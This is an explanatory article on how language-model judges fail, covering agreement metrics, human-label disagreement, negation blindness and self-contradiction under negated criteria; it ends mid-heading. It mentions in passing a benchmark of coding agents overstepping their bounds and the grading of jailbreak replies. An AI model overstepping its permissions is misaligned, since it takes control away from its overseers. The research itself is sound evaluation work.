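# How language-model judges fail: missed negations, adversarial inputs and distribution shift

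## What does a language-model judge do, and how is its error measured?

A language-model judge is a language model that grades a text, usually the output of another language model. The grade, or verdict, may be a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two answers. Researchers also call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and some call the judges model graders or autograders.

Developers began using language-model judges because the alternatives work badly on open-ended text. A program can check a multiple-choice answer or test code, but it cannot tell whether medical advice leaves out a danger. Neither can older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. People can grade this kind of text, but they are slow, and many studies need far more grades than their budgets allow. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries that Google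 shows for medical searches, covered 3,474 summaries and 41,180 grading criteria. Each criterion went to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, as a separate request.

### Forms of grading

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed three forms of grading. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer and gives a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Reference-guided grading also gives the judge a known correct answer for comparison.

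Pairwise comparison picks up small differences that single scores can miss, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 20 models make 190 pairs. Single scores require fewer judgments but tend to shift more when the judge model changes. Reference answers help most where the text under review can mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases, some of which involved elementary problems that it could solve on its own. Telling it to work out the solution before grading reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate request, and then showing it that solution as a reference, reduced them to 3.

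In the fourth form, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, works this way. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation, describes the scoring. Criteria for desirable content carry positive points, while those for errors and safety risks carry negative points, so meeting them lowers the score. An answer's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria it meets, divided by the highest positive total available.

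One wrong verdict can change an answer's score substantially. Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria, worth 5 and 3 points, and one negative criterion worth −4. An answer that meets the 5-point criterion but also contains the fault penalized by the negative one scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 12.5%. If the judge overlooks the fault, the same answer scores 5 / 8, or 62.5%. Negative criteria are common, and in the Google study, 12,218 of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid.

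A prompt for grading one criterion can be very short. This one is also invented, but it is typical of the kind:

> Below are a patient's question, an answer to it, and one criterion. Reply "met" or "not met" and give your reason in one sentence. The question is "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for my back?" The answer is "Better not. Together they raise your risk of bleeding, so ask your pharmacist about paracetamol." The criterion is "Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding."

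A sound judge returns "met", with a reason such as "the answer says that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding".

### Where verdicts end up

Most verdicts are reported only as part of an average, such as the score or win rate a benchmark uses to rank models. In safety testing, a tester sends a model hundreds of harmful requests and the judge labels each reply harmful or harmless. The share labeled harmful is the attack success rate, which testers use as a measure of risk. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, write in *Balanced Accuracy* that such rates directly inform decisions about releasing a model.

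Judges' verdicts are also used to train models. *FairJudge* (2026) lists preference-based alignment, in which a model learns from judgements about which answers are better, as a use of judges alongside evaluation. *CDRRM* (2026) generates rubrics for reward models, the models whose scores steer training. An error does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because training reinforces any answer that gets a high score, including one that doesn't deserve it. The comparisons can also be hard, because answers that one model gives to the same prompt are often close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports roughly 200% more inconsistency in judges when the candidate answers are closer in quality.

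### The claim of 80% agreement

Much of the early confidence in judges came from one 2023 result. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on tasks such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding, and collected answers from six models. They compared GPT-4's verdicts on the answers with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, which the abstract gives as "over 80%", and two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time.

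The 85% figure leaves out ties. The researchers had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 and humans agreed 66% of the time, compared with 63% between humans and 33% for random choice. Excluding ties cuts the number of votes from 1,343 to 859, so the 85% figure omits more than a third of the comparisons, presumably the closer ones. Under both ways of counting, GPT-4 agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with each other, and this seems to be the more reliable part of the finding. The pairs also varied a lot in difficulty. Agreement ranged from 70% when the two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4 itself.

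Zheng and colleagues say they largely neglected safety in MT-Bench. They also combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single preference, which does not establish that the preferred answer is right. *JudgeBench* (2024) was an attempt to test for correctness, using pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is not. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored about 57% on it when prompted to write its own reference answer before judging.

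Newer judges do much better on correctness, and MT-Bench barely registers the improvement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on both benchmarks, the newest of them from March 2026. On MT-Bench all 21 landed between 79% and 85% raw agreement. On JudgeBench they spread from 65% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to 96% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. (The researchers switched off or curtailed the models' built-in reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to judges that reason at length before they answer.)

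### Accuracy, error rates and kappa

Agreement percentages have a more basic weakness, which is that they can be high even when the judge misses most of the bad answers. Suppose people have labelled 100 answers, 90 good and 10 bad. A judge that passes all 90 good answers and 8 of the 10 bad ones agrees with the human labels 92% of the time.

| Human label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
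| Good | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Bad | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 98 | 2 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. Here the judge correctly passes 90 good answers and rejects 2 bad ones out of 100 answers, so its accuracy is 92%. The true positive rate is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 100%. The false positive rate is the share of bad answers that it passes, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Accuracy is high despite this because 90 of the 100 answers are good, so even a judge that passed every answer would score 90%.

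Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, p_e, if each kept their own overall share of passes and fails but handed them out at random:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this case the humans pass 90% and the judge passes 98%. By chance they would both pass an answer 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 of the time and both fail it 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 of the time, so p_e is 0.884. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884), about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

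The same judge also distorts the pass rate, reporting 98% when the truth is 90%. According to Collot and colleagues, the reported rate equals the true positive rate times the true share of good answers, plus the false positive rate times the share of bad ones. For a worse model that gives good answers only 70% of the time, the reported rate is 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 94%, so a real gap of 20 points between the two models shrinks to 4. The shrinkage factor, 0.2 here, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, known as Youden's J. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting it as balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones. Here that is 60%, which describes this judge more fairly than its overall accuracy of 92%.

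The meaning of "positive" depends on the judge's job, which causes a lot of confusion. For a quality judge, a false positive is a bad answer that it accepts. For a safety judge, "positive" usually means "harmful", so a false positive is a harmless answer that it calls harmful, and the more dangerous error is missing a harmful one. *Balanced Accuracy* compares two safety judges in a case with 1,000 answers, 83 of which broke the rules. The first judge missed 20 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. The second has higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%) despite missing more violations, because most of the answers are harmless. The first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%), which gives both error rates equal weight. A team that has to review every alarm by hand might reasonably want different weights.

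Kappa also has critics, because its value depends on how common each label is and can fall to zero when one label is very rare. If only one of 100 transcripts contains a violation and a judge flags a different one, agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01. Something similar happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which checks whether coding agents overstep their bounds. Kappa between Google's Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators ranged from 0.85 to −0.02 across four kinds of violation, and the paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity. That explanation is arithmetically fair, but the judge in the example still missed the only violation, which 98% agreement would have hidden. With so few violations, there may be no summary number that is very informative.

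Two figures also need to cover the same items to be comparable. Norman and colleagues found kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, against raw agreement of around 80%. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement (p_e) is one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Most of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa appears to include them.

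A single average can also hide a constant offset in a judge's scores and variation between criteria. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several measures because a judge can rank exam answers almost exactly as human markers do and still mark every one too strictly, which changes who passes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority vote of three judges grading replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria.

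### Discriminative and invariance tests

All the measures so far depend on which answers are in the sample. If few of them reverse a fact or omit a warning, the measures will barely reflect the judge's failure to detect such faults. Researchers therefore also alter answers on purpose and check whether the verdict changes.

A discriminative test makes a change that must lead a sound judge to change its verdict. For example, the warfarin answer above no longer meets the criterion if it is rewritten as "Go ahead. Together they do not raise your risk of bleeding." An invariance test makes a change after which a sound judge must keep its verdict, such as adding a blank line between the sentences.

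A judge can do well on invariance tests and badly on discriminative tests, or the reverse. In the extreme case, a judge that answers "met" to everything passes every invariance test and fails every discriminative one. More plausibly, a judge might respond to the phrase "risk of bleeding" wherever it appears, so that its verdict stays the same both when the layout changes and when the meaning is reversed. Another judge might detect the reversal but also mark an answer down for odd spacing. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between the two kinds of test on a benchmark of dangerous requests, where four judges averaged 50% on reversed answers and 72.5% to 82.5% on three changes of spacing, though each test had only ten items.

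A judge can do well on one invariance test and poorly on another. When Norman and colleagues repeated MT-Bench comparisons, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time (a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect), but it changed its verdict in 19% of comparisons when they swapped the order of the answers.

Testers have to score the original and altered versions as a pair, because a judge that rejects everything gets full marks on reversed answers alone. Each alteration must also match its label. If a paraphrase subtly changes the meaning, a correct judge will look unstable.

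### When the human labels disagree

The figures above all treat human labels as the truth, except for the scores on altered texts and on questions with a provable answer. In many fields, people disagree too much to justify this. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians grade the same 911 criteria, and they agreed on 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.51. In HealthBench's own figures, agreement between model and physician falls in the same range as agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%. A judge in that range may be as good as a doctor, or the labels may be too noisy to show how it differs from one.

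Little of the disagreement comes from some doctors being stricter than others, since physician identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Physicians disagreed most on borderline answers and tended to agree on clearly good or clearly bad ones, but part of this pattern is built in because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality from the same labels. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This suggests that better-written cases would reduce disagreement somewhat, but these categories explained only about 3% of its variation, and most of it remains unexplained.

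Some items have more than one defensible label, and a form that allows only one choice hides this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied how this affects the choice of a judge, using online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The dataset recorded one choice per rater, so they had to assume what share of the raters who picked "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Judges are usually ranked by how often they agree with the majority label. When the assumed share was 20% or less, the top-ranked of the five judges was also the best. At 30%, the top-ranked judge matched the human decision to allow or block on only 55% of comments, while another judge matched it on 84%.

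Low agreement with people can also come from the way a study handles refusals. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 judges on 20 sets of human labels. GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 on yes-or-no and other categorical labels. It reached 0.84 on one test of instruction following and fell to −0.24 on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. On that safety set, a single human rater's agreement with the pooled human label was only 0.27. The researchers filled in a random label whenever a judge declined to answer, which happened often on safety material, so some of those low scores reflect refusals more than bad grading.

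High agreement can also mislead. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because they share a bias, in which case the judge repeats the human mistake and its agreement score goes up. Discriminative tests avoid much of this problem because the tester changes an answer in a known way, such as reversing a fact, and so knows the correct verdict without relying on human ratings.

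## How well do language models handle the word "not"?

Language models had trouble with "not" long before anyone used them as judges. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on pairs such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". BERT still preferred "bird" to "tree" in the second sentence. The sentences came from a 1983 experiment that measured people's N400, an electrical brain response that is stronger for words that don't fit. After "A robin is not a", the response was also weaker for "bird" than for "tree". Despite this first reaction, people can say that "A robin is not a bird" is false.

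For a while, larger models handled negation worse than smaller ones. In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), the smallest model in the open GPT-neo family did better on negated facts than the larger ones. The paper links this to larger models memorising more of their training text. In newer families, larger models do better, but even the largest often miss a negation.

### Asking each question twice

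Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) named this problem negation blindness in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*. By their definition, a model shows it when it answers a question correctly but fails to reverse its answer for the negated version. In one example, they gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, a passage about the 1967 Monterey Pop festival. It answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when they asked who set fire to his guitar there and when they asked who did not.

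Pairing each negated question with its positive version helps separate two possible causes of a wrong answer. The model may have overlooked the "not", or it may have failed to find the fact. If it answers the positive version correctly, the second cause is unlikely. On yes-or-no questions, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 43.0% of the negated versions wrong. It got both versions wrong for 12.1% of the questions, so only the 30.9% where it got just the negated version wrong count as negation blindness.

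The score is the share of all questions on which the model gives the positive answer both times:

| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.9% | 36.0% | 49.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 67.7% | 49.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.7% | 67.1% | 42.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.7% | 34.0% | 53.4% | 26.1% |

Among the questions that a model first answered correctly, the rates range from 31% to 71%. No model does well in every format. The yes-or-no column is the hardest to interpret because the negated questions took the form "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?" Kim and colleagues chose this wording because people would also answer "yes" to "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?", but the notation is not normal English and may have caused some of the errors.

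Larger size and longer reasoning both helped models score lower, which is better here. On multiple choice, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 37 points lower than the 8-billion version. After Kim and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 examples of extended reasoning, its score on free answers fell from 46.9% to 17.4%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, still scored 35.1%. Prompting the models to think step by step lowered the average for all four, but it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on yes-or-no questions from 30.9% to 35.4%. In some of the failed chains of reasoning the model never mentioned the negation, and in others it noted the "not" but then returned to the original answer.

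Kim and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each answer was, and all the models tended to do worst on the best-known answers. This is odd if we expect knowledge of a fact to help a model rule it out.

### Tests of newer models

In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues ran a much larger paired test in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They made 105,048 pairs by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks of facts, logic and images. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid would be a good answer. Their rates cover only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form.

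| Model | Correct on original question | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

Llama and OLMo cannot read images, so their figures cover only four of the six benchmarks. When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as one city replacing another. They repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which fits the earlier result on well-known answers.

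I would not read these figures as the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 misses a "not" in ordinary text. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues used a model to filter the questions, but told it to accept unusual ones if they were grammatical. They also don't state how much reasoning they allowed GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which matters because extended reasoning removed more than half of the failures in the Qwen experiment. The scoring looks reliable, since GPT-5.6 Luna, which judged whether two answers were the same, matched the human majority in 98% of the cases checked.

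Other recent tests have had mixed results. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on logic problems in which statements depend on one another's negations, as when A holds if B does not and B holds if A does not. Logicians have several conventions for handling these problems. When the prompt didn't specify one, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same convention and agreed on all 120 items. The two models seem to treat negation systematically, at least in explicit logic problems, although their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

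However, small changes in wording can greatly affect accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy when the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not", like "unlikely" versus "not likely". The paper also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

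### What happens inside the model

Yoon and colleagues also looked for the cause. A language model processes text in a stack of layers and keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while neurons transform the information at a single position. The model predicts its next word from the numbers at the last position. To trace the effect of "not", the researchers ran a model on both versions of a question, copied selected internal values from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Gemma 3 12B, on questions where the model did change its answer, they found the following sequence:

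1. In early layers, "not" alters the numbers at the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of". In middle layers, this change reaches the last position. Almost nothing travels there directly from "not".
2. The change at the last position points in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting that direction brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.
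3. Attention heads that normally look up the answer then pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens "Madrid". Other heads strengthen the general idea of a city.
4. A small group of neurons raises a particular city, such as "Paris".

The last step is the weak point, because the neurons tend to boost the same few answers whichever answer the question excludes. If the question excludes one of those few, the model is especially likely to repeat it. When the model failed, the whole correction was still present but weaker. One attention head cut its attention to the answer-bearing words from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed.

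This explains part of the problem. When the researchers doubled the change in the selected neurons in failed cases, the model still repeated itself in 58.6% of them. They also tested whether the lookup heads supported the original answer more strongly in failed cases, which would explain the link with confidence. They did not find this in any of four models. Removing the common direction had a much smaller effect outside the Gemma family. On two factual benchmarks, the original answer appeared after removal in 57% of cases in Gemma 3 12B, 21% in Llama 3.1 8B and 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B.

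Their remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), amplifies the correction that the model already makes. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next word. ALiT sets a target score for each word:

target = original + β × (negated − original)

Here "original" and "negated" are the word's scores after the two versions of the question. Suppose Madrid originally scores 10 and Paris 6, and adding "not" changes the scores to 9 and 8. Madrid still has the higher score. ALiT raises β until Paris leads by 4 points, as Madrid did originally. This requires a β of about 2.7, which gives targets of 7.3 for Madrid and 11.3 for Paris. The correction is therefore larger when the original answer is more confident. Training also penalises changes to the answers to ordinary questions.

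Training Gemma 3 12B with ALiT on one benchmark, PopQA, raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% there and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five, with little loss of general ability. Standard methods also got the model to change its answer but had worse side effects. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one given answer over another, produced a changed answer every time on PopQA, but only 43% of the new answers were of the right type. After ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers, the model's most common answer to each type of question made up about 92% of its responses. All these tests used similar negated questions, so they don't show whether ALiT would help a model read "not" in a long text or an instruction.

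### A competing explanation

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues reached a different diagnosis in *How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026). They tested six models of about 7 billion parameters that had not yet been trained as assistants, using 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a positive prompt and a negated one, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". For each prompt they compared the model's scores for two answers, here "dog" and "frog". The right answer scored higher on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would get about 50%.

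Yet "not" moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points without the negation and by 1 point with it, the model still picks the wrong animal, but "not" has cut the lead by 4 points. Zhou and colleagues traced the remaining error to attention heads in the middle and late layers, which promote words that commonly go with "amphibian" regardless of the "not". When they disabled the attention heads from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B and from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the best layer for each model on the same prompts, so these gains are probably slightly overstated.

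Both studies found that models register the negation even when they answer wrongly, and that answering correctly involves both weakening the original answer and strengthening an alternative. They differ on where the alternative comes from. Zhou and colleagues found that models build a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". They found signs of this in over 80% of examples, and signs that the original answer was suppressed in only about 30%. According to Yoon and colleagues, the model promotes a default answer from the category without properly accounting for what the question excludes. They also attribute the failures to a weak correction, whereas Zhou and colleagues attribute them to a separate shortcut that overrides a working correction.

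Both could be right. "Not a gas" has natural opposites in "solid" and "liquid", while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city possible, so the model may have only a stock answer available. The models also differed, since Yoon and colleagues used versions trained as assistants. Neither intervention fixed everything, as we would expect if there were more than one cause. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because switching off a few attention heads in that older model made it less sensitive to negation on one dataset but had the opposite measured effect on a second.

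### "Does not recommend" and "recommends against"

Noticing the "not" is only half the job, because a reader also has to work out what it denies. Logicians distinguish two kinds of opposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back to Aristotle. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true. They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. The contradictory of "the answer recommends ibuprofen" is "the answer does not recommend ibuprofen". "The answer recommends against ibuprofen" is a contrary. The difference shows up when an answer is silent on the matter:

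| Answer to a patient with back pain | Does not recommend ibuprofen | Recommends against ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| "Take ibuprofen." | False | False |
| "Rest and use a heat pack." | True | False |
| "Avoid ibuprofen." | True | True |

Everyday English blurs this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I don't want to go", which usually means "I want not to go" rather than just that the desire is absent. Linguists call this neg-raising. It depends partly on the verb: "She doesn't think it's safe" suggests that she thinks it's unsafe, but "She doesn't know it's safe" doesn't. *The lexical and grammatical sources of neg-raising inferences* (2019) collected human judgements for nearly every English verb that takes a clause in this way. In its best-fitting model, some of these readings came from particular verbs and others from sentence structure.

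A model that reads "does not recommend" as "recommends against" may be following normal usage, so a test should not automatically count that as missing the negation. Lee and colleagues built the *Thunder-NUBench* benchmark around such distinctions. It contrasts the negation of a whole sentence with similar sentences, including ones that negate only one part and ones that merely conflict with the original. A rubric should spell out the intended meaning. If an answer must warn the patient, the criterion should be "recommends against ibuprofen", since "does not recommend ibuprofen" also gives credit to an answer that never mentions the drug.

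## Does a judge notice when the question or criterion is negated?

A negation can appear in the instruction that the graded answer had to follow, or in the judge's own question or criterion. The earliest tests dealt with instructions. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the user's instruction. For an extra subset called NEGATION, they took ordinary instructions with helpful answers and had GPT-4 write an unhelpful answer to each. They then changed each instruction to ask for an unhelpful answer, which made the unhelpful answer the right choice. A control subset, NORMAL, used the same pairs with the original instructions.

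| Judge | NORMAL | NEGATION | NEGATION, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 99.2% | 84.7% | 29.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 98.3% | 80.5% | 51.7% |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 99.2% | 20.3% | 33.1% |
| Falcon 180B | 97.5% | 9.3% | 32.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.2% | 5.9% | 19.5% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so Llama 2 was choosing the helpful answer almost every time, whatever the instruction said. Step-by-step reasoning made two of the better judges much less accurate. Zeng and colleagues found that these judges often omitted the request for an unhelpful answer from their reasoning and argued sensibly for the helpful one.

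The test exaggerates ChatGPT's failure rate because Zeng and colleagues kept the pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong. A request for a bad answer is also strange, and a judge trained to value helpfulness might choose the helpful answer even after taking the request into account. GPT-4 had almost no trouble with the subset, so it mostly shows how weak the other judges of 2023 were.

### Asking whether a text is toxic or non-toxic

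In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) negated the judge's question. They asked 14 judges whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. They did the same for the truthfulness of answers, the grammar of sentences, and replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreak task had 300 items and the others had 1,000 each. Every judge had to think step by step before answering yes or no. Giving the same answer to both versions counted as a contradiction.

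| Judge | Truth | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean towards yes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3% | 32.7% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 16.7% | −2.9 |
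| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |

Larger models generally gave contradictory answers less often, but Qwen 2.5 14B did so on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the 7B version. Its results on the other tasks look ordinary, and Hwang and colleagues don't explain the exception. The cause could be a reaction to one phrase or a fault in the setup. A team that asked only one version of the question would not have found the problem. The newest judges tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, date from August 2025.

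A contradiction rate also puts a floor under the error rate. Suppose a text is toxic, so the right answers are "yes" to "is it toxic?" and "no" to "is it non-toxic?". A judge that says yes twice gets only the second question wrong, and one that says no twice gets only the first wrong. If the text is harmless, the same holds in reverse. Each contradiction therefore contains exactly one wrong answer, while a consistent pair contains either none or two:

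average error = ½ × contradiction rate + share of items wrong under both wordings

The average error must be at least 2.8% for GPT-5-mini, 11.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 33.1% for Llama 3.2 1B. For Qwen 2.5 14B on toxicity, the minimum is 35.5%. The true figures may be much higher, because Hwang and colleagues don't report how often the judges were consistently wrong.

### Leaning towards yes or no

The last column of the table shows how far the share of "yes" answers, over both wordings, is above or below 50%. A judge that never contradicted itself would score zero, since each pair would contain one yes and one no. All four Llama models in the study leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the six Qwen models went both ways. Hwang and colleagues take this as a trait of each model family, but the evidence is weak because each family has only four to six models and most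 of them lean by less than 3 points.

The lean determines how much the wording changes a reported rate. A tester can compute the share of toxic texts by counting either the yeses to the first question or the noes to the second. The two results differ by the share of no-no pairs minus the share of yes-yes pairs, which is twice the size of the lean. For GPT-5, the difference is about 2.8 points across all four tasks, with the negated question giving the higher figure. For Qwen 2.5 3B, it is 36 points.

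A judge's overall rate can be stable between wordings even when its answers are inconsistent. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on about two thirds of the items, but its overall rate differed by only 0.4 points between the wordings because its yes-yes and no-no pairs almost cancelled out across the four tasks.

### Other causes of contradictions

Some contradictions would occur even if the question stayed the same, because a model can give different answers on different runs. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times with identical prompts, its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, so this noise explains little of its 5.7% contradiction rate. They ran this check only on GPT-5-mini, one of the steadiest judges. They also did not test rewording the question without negating it, so general sensitivity to wording could account for some of the effect.

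The two jailbreak questions also aren't exact opposites. One asks whether the reply provided "actionable, concrete guidance", and the other asks whether it *avoided* such guidance. A vague reply that names one usable tactic arguably does neither, so a judge could defensibly answer no to both. Answering yes to both is still inconsistent, because a reply can't both provide guidance and avoid it. The other three pairs of questions are close to exact opposites. Without the jailbreak task, the average falls from 5.8% to 4.1% for GPT-5 but only from 5.7% to 5.4% for GPT-5-mini.

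GPT-5's explanations suggest that many contradictions are not missed negations. In one case, the forbidden goal was a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered yes when asked whether the reply gave concrete guidance, explaining that the reply listed specific design elements. It also answered yes when asked whether the reply avoided such guidance, explaining that the reply was only a generic description. The second answer took account of the word "avoid" but applied a different standard of what counts as concrete. In such a case, a clearer definition might help more than better handling of negation.

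*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes a way to read a model's judgment from its internal numbers and compares the readings for a question and its negation. On examples where the two verdicts disagreed, the readings still predicted the verdict on the original question with an AUROC of 0.953. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readings under the two wordings were nearly identical in the middle layers and diverged only in later ones. This suggests that the model often reaches the same judgment both times and goes wrong when turning it into an answer.

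Judges that give scores have a similar weakness. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a rubric's scale but kept the description of each level, so if 5 used to mean "fully correct", 1 now did. A sound judge should pick the same description as before. The study converted the reversed scores back and measured their agreement with the judge's original scores. To account for noise, it compared this with the agreement between the original scores and a repeat run on the unchanged rubric. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 30 of them the drop exceeded the study's threshold of 0.02. The judges apparently relied partly on the usual meaning of high and low numbers.

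### Reversing the criterion or the answer

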